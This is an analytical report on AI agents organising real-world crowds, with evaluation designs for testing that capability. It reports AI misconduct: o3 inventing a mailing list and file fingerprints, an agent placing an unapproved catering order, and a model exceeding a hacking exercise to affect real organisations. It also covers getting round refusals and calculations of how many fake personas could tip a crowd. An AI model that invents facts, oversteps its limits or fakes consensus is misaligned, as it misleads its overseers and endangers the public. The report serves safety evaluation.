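o3 also told the others about a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. The agents saved this to their memories as a fact and spent four days looking for the file, although several people told them there was no such list. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a log that a language model summarised, adds that o3 even reported digital fingerprints for the missing files. Working as a team made this error worse, because each agent treated the others' notes as confirmation.

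Websites' defences against automated accounts also hindered the agents. Some sites asked for a phone number or proof of identity, and most of the agents could not solve the picture puzzles used to block software. A text-message check stopped o3 from publishing an invitation on the events site Partiful.

After about three weeks, the organisers told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a public park. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. The agents then shared sign-up forms, but they retyped the long web addresses from memory, so nobody could open the forms until viewers taught the agents to paste the links. Two days before the event, the agents discovered that eight people had signed up.

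The organisers provided someone to stream the event but told the agents to find their own host. The day before the event, Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for one on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo, who worked with a research group on AI welfare, volunteered. In *Primary Hope*, Schiavo recalls bringing a laptop and a satellite internet connection, reading the story aloud and counting the audience's votes on how it should continue. When one choice led to a slide that made no sense, she told the agents, and they rewrote the slides while people waited.

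AI Digest counted 23 guests. Schiavo writes that they were mostly people she knew, including one of her bosses and her fiancé, along with others interested in AI safety. Her friendships might therefore explain part of the turnout, just as most of the extra votes in the Facebook experiments came through friends. But at least eight people had signed up before she volunteered, and one guest reported flying in from Texas.

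Afterwards the agents tried to thank Schiavo by ordering a cheese pizza, but they had no credit card. While they were trying one delivery website after another, a stranger from a running club's picnic offered the group three cheese pizzas that his club couldn't finish. Someone who saw only the request and the pizzas would have wrongly credited the agents with getting them.

### Newer agents and more human help

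A technology meetup took place at a hotel in Manchester on 1 April 2026. Its web page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), says that an AI agent called Gaskell organised it entirely. Gaskell runs on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* reports, however, that three people oversaw a team of seven agents. Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, said he was still experimenting.

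Gaskell pitched the event to journalists and offered the same "exclusive" to more than one. When Semafor's reporter asked which others it had contacted, Gaskell refused to tell her, saying the list was confidential. It then sent her its raw activity logs, which contained the names. The logs also showed that another agent had lost its email access for placing a £1,426 catering order without approval. That agent had placed a real order, while o3's invented budget had mostly wasted time.

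The AI Village tried again that June with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, another summary written by a language model, the agents had less than a week to prepare a showcase of their work in San Francisco. This time the organisers had assigned Schiavo to help. Schiavo offered two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one the agents chose and did the shopping. The agents noticed a wrong street number before it went on the flyers and tested their plans by imagining a shy guest who would not ask for help.

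More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did. During the show some agents missed their cues, and one went silent twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently called it a utility knife, a strap and a white rectangle.

| Event | What the agents did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, June 2025 | Story, slides, sign-up forms and posts | The decision to use a park, technical help, a host and a video stream |
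| Manchester, April 2026 | Pitches to journalists and a catering order, among other tasks | Three overseers, the talks, and sponsorship from the hotel and others |
| San Francisco, June 2026 | Plans, printed material, web games and parts of the show | A rental agreement, shopping, a newsletter advert, a host and helpers |

The audience in San Francisco fell from 23 to 15 even though the models had improved a great deal, so attendance at a single party is a poor measure of an agent's ability. The second group prepared far faster than the first, but an experienced organiser worked for it from the first day, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from her. Developers have since released stronger models, so the failures of June 2026 do not show what the latest agents cannot do.

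Novelty probably drew many of the guests. Schiavo says that she volunteered mostly out of curiosity and suspects that the others came for the same reason. The Manchester page prominently advertised Gaskell's role and invited AI developers and anyone curious about AI, while the second San Francisco event was a showcase of the agents. Nobody ran a matching event under a human organiser's name, so the size of this effect is unknown. If harmless gatherings are used as a proxy test for dangerous ones, advertising the AI's role may exaggerate what an agent could do in secret. The novelty will also fade as such events become ordinary. An AI organiser may already put some people off, as happened with those who told Botivist that they would not collaborate with bots.

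### The parade that did not exist

A much larger crowd formed in Dublin on 31 October 2024 without any such attraction. Walfisz (2024), in *Thousands go to fake AI-invented Dublin Halloween parade*, reports that thousands of people gathered between Parnell Square and Temple Bar for a parade that nobody had organised. A website called My Spirit Halloween had announced the parade and credited it to Macnas, a real arts company from Galway. IrishCentral (2024) reproduces the notice in which police told people that no parade was scheduled and asked them to disperse safely.

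Nobody seems to have established who or what wrote the listing, though headlines blamed AI. The website's owner told *Wired* that AI's part was "10 per cent or 20 per cent" and that people did the rest, according to The Irish Post's *Website owner behind non-existent Dublin Halloween parade*. He told BBC News NI that the mistake was a human error by one of his writers. He had reason to play down AI's role, since he was denying that the site was a scam. Ciarán O'Connor, who studies disinformation at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, estimated that at least 30% of the site's content was made with AI assistance, as TweakTown's *AI fools thousands of people to show up* reports. Both figures describe the website's work in general, so neither shows whether a person or a program invented this parade.

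Even if AI wrote the whole listing, the text may have mattered less than where people found it. Indicator's *Faked Up 25*, a newsletter about online deception, called the hoax "an SEO success", meaning the page did well in search engines. O'Connor also linked the site to several fake Facebook pages that promoted it and to photographs from real Macnas parades. He thought the site was meant to earn money from advertising. If so, it needed people to visit its pages but did not need them to gather in the street.

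The agents in San Francisco spent a month attracting 23 people to an event that hardly anyone had been looking for. In Dublin, many people already wanted to see a Halloween parade, and going was free and seemed safe, so they needed only a time, a place and a believable organiser. A false notice that sent people somewhere dangerous would work the same way, at least until they arrived and saw that something was wrong.

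### Hiring people by the task

Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let software pay strangers to do tasks, as human handlers already do on Telegram. An AI agent can connect to the site directly, without a browser. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), the agent can search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, check the evidence that the work is done and release the payment, which the site holds until then.

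Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February, about two weeks after its launch. They found that 99 (32.7%) had come through programmatic channels, which are connections meant for software. The site's account labels distinguish these from tasks that people post through the web page.

A person can write a short script that posts tasks in bulk, so the use of a programmatic channel does not prove that an AI made the decision. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. They found that 42% of consecutive pairs of programmatic posts were less than a minute apart, compared with 17% of pairs from the web page. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some tasks reused the same wording, and some told workers to send their results to an address that only a program would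 read. This is good evidence of automation, but a person's script would leave the same traces. The count of 99 could also miss some automated posts, since software can operate the web page.

To look for abuse, the two researchers separately labelled every task as relevant to security or not. They then discussed their disagreements and sorted the relevant tasks into six categories.

| Category | Tasks |
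|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information about places, people and organisations | 12 |
| Creating accounts for fraudulent use | 8 |
| Faking popularity on social media | 5 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 |
| Standing in for another person, for example in job interviews | 4 |
| Getting round login checks | 1 |

They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

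κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The study reports a kappa of 0.86 for the first round of labels, but this does not fit its other figures. The researchers disagreed on 24 of the 303 tasks, so they agreed on 92.1%. If each of them had marked about 17% of tasks as relevant, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, which gives

κ = (0.921 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.72.

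That is still reasonable agreement. A larger problem is that the six categories contain 35 tasks, but a later part of the study counts 51 cases of abuse. The share of abusive tasks is therefore between 12% and 17%. Neither is high for a site of this kind. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people, involved abuse.

Some tasks also look more alarming in summary than in full. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an agent that requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, with no sign that a human had reviewed the request. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what appears to be the same listing, in which the item is a cold Pepsi.

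None of the six categories involves gathering a crowd. The closest is faking popularity, where one task offered 500 people a dollar each to follow an account. The median task on the site attracted 29 applicants, but the study's figures imply that posters had filled only 0.8% to 2.4% of the 12,049 places on offer. People may have done more work than this suggests. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it, sent proof and never heard back, so the poster got the follow without paying.

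Simple screening could catch much of the abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules, such as flagging requests to move the conversation to another app, which picked out 51 abusive tasks and only one harmless one. The rules would probably do worse on new tasks, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 tasks they tested them on, and people could evade them by rewording their tasks. Zhu and Cai add that the study covers one site on one day, so it is weak evidence of how common such abuse is elsewhere.

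### When the hired person does not know the purpose

English law has long held that a person who uses someone unknowing to carry out a crime is the one who committed it. Lawyers call the unknowing person an innocent agent. Krook gives the old case of Saunders, who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, because she had not known about the poison.

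The rule works less well if an AI system takes Saunders's place. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and arrange its meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the people it hired may have thought the business was genuine. The agent is not a legal person, so no court can convict it, which leaves what Krook calls a responsibility gap.

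The gap mostly disappears if the user asked for the crime, because the user is then guilty even though others carried it out. Hired people may also be guilty if they knew the purpose, or suspected it and chose not to ask.

Cases in between are harder, such as when a user wants a minor crime but the agent commits a more serious one. Krook, relying on the 1984 decision *Chan Wing-siu*, writes that the user's guilt would depend on whether they foresaw this as a possible outcome. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now evidence that someone intended to assist or encourage a crime, and does not replace that intention. Where a crime requires intent, a user may therefore be harder to convict than Krook suggests. The change matters less for offences that require only recklessness, since a user who gives an agent money and a vague instruction may be taking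 an unreasonable risk.

Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired people where the risks are common knowledge, meaning that a prosecutor would not have to prove intent. He would also apply it to developers for some kinds of public harm. The case for holding users responsible is fairly strong, because they choose to run the agent and can limit what it spends. The case is much weaker for the people the agent hires. RentAHuman's data listed the poster as human in 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from programmatic channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether they were working for a machine.

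With a crowd, each person may know even less. Suppose the agent in the earlier invented example, whose owner told it to hurt a rival firm, hires 30 drivers to collect parcels from the rival's warehouse at nine o'clock. There are no parcels, and the vans block the gate all morning. Each driver accepted an ordinary job and could not have learned of the plan from his own booking. A court might have to decide whether the owner is responsible for the blockade if he wanted to harm the firm but never thought of using vans.

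## Can AI agents fake a crowd that draws in a real one?

An AI agent that cannot pay people to turn up might instead make it look as though others have already joined. Many people wait to see what others do before they act, so invented supporters could in principle bring out real ones. This kind of deception is usually called synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree.

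### The argument about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers in *Science*, makes the best-known case for concern. It describes swarms of AI personas that keep the same identities and memories for long periods and work across several platforms with little supervision. They pursue a shared aim but vary their wording and adapt to people's replies. For example, five personas might chat about tomatoes in a gardening group for months, then all express the same opinion about an election. Other members might take this for the group's view because they hear it from five familiar names.

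The argument has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker as it goes on.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Language models write believable text and can change people's beliefs | Experiments with people |
| AI agents can coordinate without detailed instructions | Experiments and simulations with AI agents |
| Swarms join communities and keep up believable identities for months | Forecast from what the technology can already do |
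| People mistake the swarm for independent supporters and follow it | Forecast, drawing on research into conformity |
| The change in opinion leads to mass action or helps to justify emergency rule | Forecast |

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments respond. Their argument also relies heavily on some of its citations. To support the idea that scattered agents can influence a whole network, they cite Shirado and Christakis's colour-matching game, in which the players were paid volunteers who all wanted the same result.

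They also argue that AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human labour, which limited Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016. But few people saw much of what the agency posted on Twitter, which suggests that its main problem was getting noticed. Cheaper labour would solve that problem only if the personas could get into communities where people listen to them.

### One fake participant

Granovetter's threshold model shows how much a single invented supporter could matter. In his altered crowd of 100, there is one instigator, two people have a threshold of 2, and the other 97 have thresholds from 3 to 99, with one person at each. The instigator acts alone because nobody has a threshold of 1.

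Now suppose the same 100 people are in a group chat, deciding whether to join an online pile-on by counting the members who say they have joined. Let N(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower, r the number of real participants and s the number of fakes. Then

r(t + 1) = N(r(t) + s).

One fake account and the instigator look like a crowd of 2, which is enough for both people with a threshold of 2 to join. The three real participants and the fake then make 4, which brings in two more people, and this continues until all 100 have joined. Once three real people have joined, the fake account's owner could delete it and the other 97 would still follow.

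A fake can also replace a missing instigator. In Granovetter's imaginary city, 37% of crowds had no instigator. If each of those crowds could see one convincing fake, anyone with a threshold of 1 would act, and the share of all crowds in which nobody acted would fall to 0.98^100, or about 13%.

To restart a stalled crowd, an organiser needs enough fakes to cover the gap:

s = next threshold − number of real participants.

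In the invented city, the crowd stalled at 250 because the next 750 people would join only once they saw 300. Adding 50 fake participants would bring in those 750, and the resulting crowd of 1,000 real people would draw 2,000 more.

### When the fakes fail

These calculations assume that people believe the fakes are real, count them like anyone else and become more willing to join as the total rises. They also assume a small gap. If the next person in the group chat had a threshold of 40, the organiser would need 39 fakes alongside one real participant, and one suspicious member would be enough to expose them.

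People who arrive at a street gathering can see how many others are there. The 50 fakes in the city are not exposed this way, because the people they attract find a crowd of thousands, as promised. But suppose the next group consists of only 300 people, who will not act without 900 others. An organiser could invent 650 supporters to bring the apparent total to 900, but only 550 people would turn up. The 300 would see that they had been misled and go home. Fakes can therefore help a crowd grow, but it will stay together only if its members find as many real people there as they require.

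Friends are harder to fake than strangers. In Granovetter's example, a man joins once half the crowd has, and he gives his 20 friends double weight. Suppose none of his friends has joined but 40 of the 80 strangers have, so his weighted count is 40 out of 120. If ten friends joined, the count would rise to 60 out of 120, which is enough. It would take 40 new strangers, all taking part, to reach half, because they also increase the total (80 out of 160). If he counts only his friends, no number of strangers will persuade him.

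A large fake crowd can even keep people away. In the Hong Kong experiment, students became less likely to march after learning that more of their fellow students planned to go than they had thought. A fake crowd may also attract opponents, as the Russian-run event outside the Houston mosque did.

### Planted members in groups of people

Planted participants can change what real people do, at least in a naming game. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random and shown a picture of a face. Each pair earned money for typing the same name and lost money for typing different ones. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used another name.

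In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most players switched to it. In one comparison, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The experiment was small, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Their players lost money by disagreeing with a partner and had no reason to prefer one name over another, which is more like choosing which app a group will use than deciding whether to risk arrest. A swarm would have a much better chance in a small community, because making up a quarter of the whole group takes one fake for every three real members. A chat with 300 real members would need 100 fakes, and a city of 100,000 people who all mixed freely would need about 33,000.

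The confederates stood in for people, and it is less certain that AI personas would have the same influence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AIs at once, cites experiments in which groups of AI personas that shared participants' identities encouraged behaviour such as donating. It also notes that pressure to fit in with a group is generally weaker when the other members are machines, though a successful swarm would hide that its members were machines.

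In a field experiment on the discussion site Reddit, giving users small awards with a friendly message did not make them more active on the site. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave the awards from two accounts, one that looked human and one that was openly a bot. The study covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a control group that received nothing. People who received an award from the bot as a lottery prize wrote slightly less, but this could be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. Recipients were more likely to write back to the account that looked human than to the bot. One award is a much weaker influence than months of conversation, and Oda and colleagues say that more sophisticated schemes might succeed.

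### A propaganda campaign without people

The most detailed study of a swarm at work, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), simulated a social network of 50 AI agents, with no human targets. Ten agents were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, and half of them leaned towards the campaign's views.

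The researchers ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions: the operators knew only their goal, they also knew who their teammates were, or they held regular discussions and voted on a strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Voted on strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
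| Original posts on the network with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary agents' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary agents' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Operators who were told who their teammates were promoted one another about as much as operators who held meetings. But even operators who weren't told gave 82% of their re-shares to other operators, who made up only 9 of the 49 agents (18%) whose posts each could re-share. This was probably because they were all promoting the same hashtag.

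The results for the campaign's reach are less certain. Each condition had only three runs, so the rise in hashtag use could easily be chance, and the operators' audience did not become more diverse. Some of the significance tests also treat every pair of operators as independent evidence, although each operator belongs to nine pairs.

Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the team later found consistent results with 500 agents. He quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying such campaigns are "already technically possible". The study supports the claim that the agents can coordinate with each other. It provides no evidence about whether they can persuade people, because a language model playing a voter can re-share a post without having a vote, a job to lose or friends who might disapprove.

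Researchers have also found tipping points in populations made up only of AI agents. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had copies of a language model play a naming game much like Centola's, with some agents committed to one word. They then estimated how many committed agents a large population would need, using a mathematical model checked against the simulations. With one DeepSeek model, 3% were enough to replace a particular word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Some changes happened without any committed agents, while others were impossible with any number of them.

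A swarm could sometimes use fewer committed agents in total by moving the population to a third word first, but fewer than 10% of such detours had this effect. The 3% figure is more relevant to networks of AI assistants, which a small hostile group might be able to steer even if the assistants' owners would have resisted. It can't be used to estimate how many fakes would tip a human group.

### Protests that existed only on TikTok

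In September 2026, fact-checkers found a wave of AI-made videos that showed large far-right protests in European cities. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) reported that experts thought the aim was to increase polarisation. According to *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*, an account of the investigation by the German fact-checking site Faktenfackel, the videos had appeared over four months and covered Germany, France, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and Britain. Some had more than 300,000 views. They typically showed a chanting crowd with flags and a supposed television reporter. One Portuguese video showed a building where the river Tagus flows.

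None of the protests in the videos took place, and Faktenfackel describes no real crowd that formed because of them. This is weak evidence that fake crowds cannot attract real ones, because the videos typically ended by asking viewers to comment rather than go anywhere. Nobody has established who made them. TikTok removed the ones Euronews had examined, but similar material kept appearing. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) describes a video of another invented British march, which was circulating in late November.

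Some people make such videos only for money. *TikTok polarization industry* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 550 accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-made protest videos about 18 countries, with a total of 89 million views. A person who ran several of the accounts said the videos attracted followers quickly, and the owner could then sell the account or earn money from TikTok. One account supported both candidates in Chile's presidential election within hours.

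A campaign in Moldova was a better test because it called for protests on a specific date, 25 March 2026. *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026), by DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation, describes at least 25 accounts that used AI-generated crowds to urge people to join. One new account gained more than 140,000 views in a week. DFRLab recorded no protest anywhere in the country that day.

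The campaign apparently drew no real crowd, even though it had a large audience and a definite date for the protest. The accounts' videos had attracted 26.3 million likes, comments and other reactions, but many of the videos had nothing to do with the protest. Three established local influencers accounted for about 90% of that figure, so the campaign relied heavily on real people's audiences. Police and journalists had also exposed the network, which may have discouraged people from going. One failure doesn't show that the method never works, and these accounts mostly broadcast videos, whereas Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to get to know people.

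### Supply, demand and attention

The failure in Moldova is roughly what sceptics would have predicted. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand, not supply, limits how much false content people consume. Anyone who wants such content can already find plenty, and most people see very little of it. AI can produce more posts, but people have no more time to read them, so reaching an audience remains the hard part. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) add that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen.

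Much of the later evidence fits this argument. The video maker who spoke to Maldita.es chose subjects by following the news, and so was responding to existing demand. Fake crowds can also follow real ones. After a far-right rally in London drew up to 150,000 people in September 2025, Euronews (2025) found people sharing unrelated videos as proof that similar protests were spreading across Europe. The people sharing them did not need AI, because old footage of a different crowd was enough.

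The sceptics' argument is weaker for synthetic consensus. A reader gains little from a tenth copy of a false story, but ten people who say they are going to a protest are more persuasive than one. Low average exposure is also less reassuring for crowds than for elections. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that a small group of very active partisans consumes most false content, and these may be the people most willing to turn up.

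Attention has also proved easier to capture than one might expect from the argument. The maker of the videos that Maldita.es found said that an account could gain 50,000 followers in three or four days. The videos averaged about 15,000 views each, but a view lasts a few seconds and doesn't commit the viewer to anything.

The most important change since 2023 is experimental evidence that a few minutes of conversation with a language model can get people to sign petitions and give money, though the researchers paid participants to take part. Simon, Altay and Mercier had set aside the possibility that chatbots posing as people might form relationships with many users and then mislead them, because it was entirely speculative at the time. No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence, in which AI personas join a real community, earn its members' trust and then persuade them to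 turn up somewhere by pretending that others are going.

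## How could the capability be tested before a model is released?

Researchers could not ethically run a direct test, which would give an AI system a target and a budget, let it contact real people, and count how many showed up to do harm. The recruits might consent, but the people they attacked would not have, and neither would bystanders who joined because they saw others joining. Researchers also couldn't reliably stop the crowd, since on Granovetter's account it can keep growing after whoever started it has left. Telling the recruits beforehand that the harm was pretend would protect everyone, but then the test would not measure whether people will do something dangerous.

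A test can affect the public even when nobody intends it to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October, including live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. An AI organiser has to contact people to do its job, so testers would have to limit whom it may contact, what it may spend and which messages it may send without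 a person's approval.

### Six substitutes

Each substitute leaves out something that keeps people away from a real riot, or something that draws them in.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stages | Whether a model can do one job, such as finding contacts | Whether the jobs add up to a crowd | Either way |
| Refusals | Whether a model declines harmful requests | What it does when a request looks innocent | Too reassuring |
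| Persuasion trials | How much a conversation changes a person's beliefs or choices | Finding an audience, and people's influence on one another | Too high for risky action, too low if a few recruits would draw in many more |
| Uplift trials | How many more people organisers gather with AI | An AI that organises alone | Too low if organisers are new to the tool |
| Harmless gatherings | Whether an AI can bring people to a real place | Fear of arrest and moral objections | Too high in absolute numbers |
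| Simulated populations | How AI agents react to messages and to one another | Whether people would react the same way | Hard to predict |

Tests of single stages take the fewest resources. For example, UK AISI published RealityTest in June 2026, which tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. This matters for swarms because a persona that admits to being software can't pass as a neighbour. RealityTest does not show whether anyone would follow the persona's advice.

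A model can also do well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to finish the whole job. If an event requires ten tasks and a model completes each one 90% of the time, it completes all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 98% per task, it completes all ten 82% of the time. Two models with similar scores on each task could therefore differ greatly in how reliably they organise an event. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and final, but agents can retry, and in the AI Village people repeatedly stepped in to help. Testing one stage at a time can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because improvements at several stages multiply.

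### Why refusals are a poor guide

Refusal tests are easy to run in large numbers. Outside testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. But an organiser seldom needs an overtly harmful answer. A message asking people to be outside the town hall at seven and to bring their friends could be for a carol concert or a riot. A determined user can also repeat a refused request. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one answer.

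A good refusal score can also mislead. Claude Haiku refused every blunt request to fake a consensus, but when Shah and colleagues tried a subtler request on seven models, it scored highest for enabling manipulation (2.6 out of 5). A small Qwen model that had refused only one of the ten blunt requests scored lowest (1.6), though this may partly reflect weak writing, since it was also poor at honest advocacy. If the testers had ranked the models by refusals alone, Haiku would have come first, and they would have learned little about how the models handle the kind of request a careful organiser would make.

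A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions a company gives it before the user types anything. Shah and colleagues added a short instruction telling the model to keep other groups' concerns in view and redirect manipulative requests. This lowered GPT-5.4's manipulation score under the subtle request from 2.1 to 1.3. Testers should therefore test both the bare model and the product people will use, particularly if outsiders will be able to remove the instruction.

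### Persuasion trials before release

In persuasion trials, researchers observe people instead of judging a model's text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 British participants, similar in design to a larger study DeepMind published later. Some people talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both outperformed the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

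The trial compared 421 people who talked to the AI with 189 who read the cards, so it could detect only fairly large effects. If 20% of the card readers signed a petition, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% among people who talked to the AI, but would usually miss a rise to 23%. It is therefore adequate for finding a model that could sway a large share of the people who talk to it, but not one that adds three participants per hundred, which could be enough to restart a stalled crowd.

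Both of DeepMind's studies tested conversations with one person at a time. King wrote in March 2026 that the company would next examine how sound, images, video and agent abilities affect manipulation. She said the company was also looking for ethical ways to test people on deeply held personal beliefs, where they may be easier to influence. Even with these additions, the tests would leave out the effect of seeing friends or neighbours take part.

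### Inviting people to a litter-pick

Researchers could use a harmless event, such as a Saturday litter-pick, to test whether an AI organiser brings in more people than a human one. They would recruit residents who agree to receive invitations to local events and randomly assign each resident to one of the organisers. Both organisers would have a week, the same budget and the same rules about what they may claim. At the park, a steward would scan a code from each invitation, so the researchers don't have to rely on people's later accounts of whether they attended.

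If 2% of one group and 3% of the other would come, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. About 115 people would come for the better organiser and 76 for the other. With only 500 invitations each, the expected turnouts would be 15 and 10, and the trial would have about a 17% chance of detecting the difference.

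This calculation treats everyone as deciding alone. To let people influence one another, the researchers would have to assign whole groups, such as clubs or streets, to one organiser. Members of a group tend to behave alike, so each additional member provides less new information. With m people in a group, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intra-group correlation, is 0 if members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all do the same thing. For groups of 50 and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each organiser would then need about 13,200 people in 264 groups.

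The researchers could easily underestimate ρ. If most groups stay at home and a few turn out, as Granovetter's model suggests they might, ρ could be much higher. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 15.7 and each organiser needs about 60,000 people. Smaller groups would be cheaper to study, but a group of ten is too small to test people who would join only after 20 others had.

Giving the AI and the human organiser equal lists of people to contact also removes one of the AI's main advantages, which is how many people it can reach. Suppose the human persuades 3% of people and the AI only 2%, but in a week on the same budget the human can talk to 1,000 people and the AI to 10,000. The human would bring 30 people and the AI would bring 200. A full test would need to compare them with equal lists and again with equal budgets.

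The novelty of an AI organiser could also distort the result, as it may have at the AI Village's events. The researchers could tell everyone that the organiser might be a person or an AI and reveal which one afterwards. This avoids lying to participants and gives both organisers the same novelty, although some people will guess which they have. A further group should receive an ordinary bulk email. If the email produced the same turnout, neither organiser would have improved on a tool that already exists. The trial should also use dozens of human organisers, because otherwise the result might mostly reflect one person's charm.

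A turnout of 3% at a litter-pick does not predict a turnout of 3% at a riot. The ratio between the organisers' turnouts may carry over better, but that is uncertain too. Researchers could test this safely by making some events less convenient, for example by holding them at seven in the morning or an hour's journey away. If the AI's advantage disappeared at those events, it would be hard to argue that it would persist when participants risked prison.

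Finding no difference would be only partly reassuring. If 2% of the 3,800 people in each group came, the 95% confidence interval would still include an AI advantage of about 0.6 percentage points, which would mean nearly a third more attendees.

### Giving AI to organisers

The litter-pick compares an AI with human organisers, but misuse is more likely to involve a person who uses AI. An uplift trial would test this by randomly giving some volunteer organisers an AI system and leaving the rest with their usual tools. DeepMind's Gemini report cites early results from a similar trial in biology by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, some with language models and some with only the internet. Such trials are useful because laboratory work depends on practical skill that a written test may not capture, and getting strangers to come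 to a park probably does too.

In this design, the researchers compare organisers, so the number of organisers matters most. Suppose those with ordinary tools bring 20 people on average, with a standard deviation of 20. To detect an uplift ratio of 1.5, which means an average of 30 people, each group would need

2 × 7.85 × 20² ÷ 10² ≈ 63 organisers.

Each group would need about 1,570 organisers to detect a ratio of 1.1. A trial with 126 organisers and as many small events is expensive but possible. A trial with more than 3,000 of each probably isn't feasible, so a modest uplift would go unnoticed.

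The choice of volunteers affects the result. Novices may gain a lot because the AI supplies knowledge that an experienced campaigner already has, but they may also waste their first week learning to use it. Someone planning a riot might gain less than either group if followers want to know the organiser personally before trusting them. The trial should include both novices and experts and give them time to practise.

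### Rebuilding an election with AI agents

Testing on simulated people avoids the ethical problem. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, recreated the 2010 Facebook voting experiment with 20,000 AI agents. They took the agents' ages, jobs and education from US census data and their connections from a real Twitter network. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the agents, with the more capable versions playing people who had more education or more demanding jobs. The agents read posts, reacted to them and reported how likely they were to vote, then answered yes or no on election day. Some saw a slogan urging them to vote. Others saw the slogan along with the number of users who planned to vote and which of the accounts they followed were among them.

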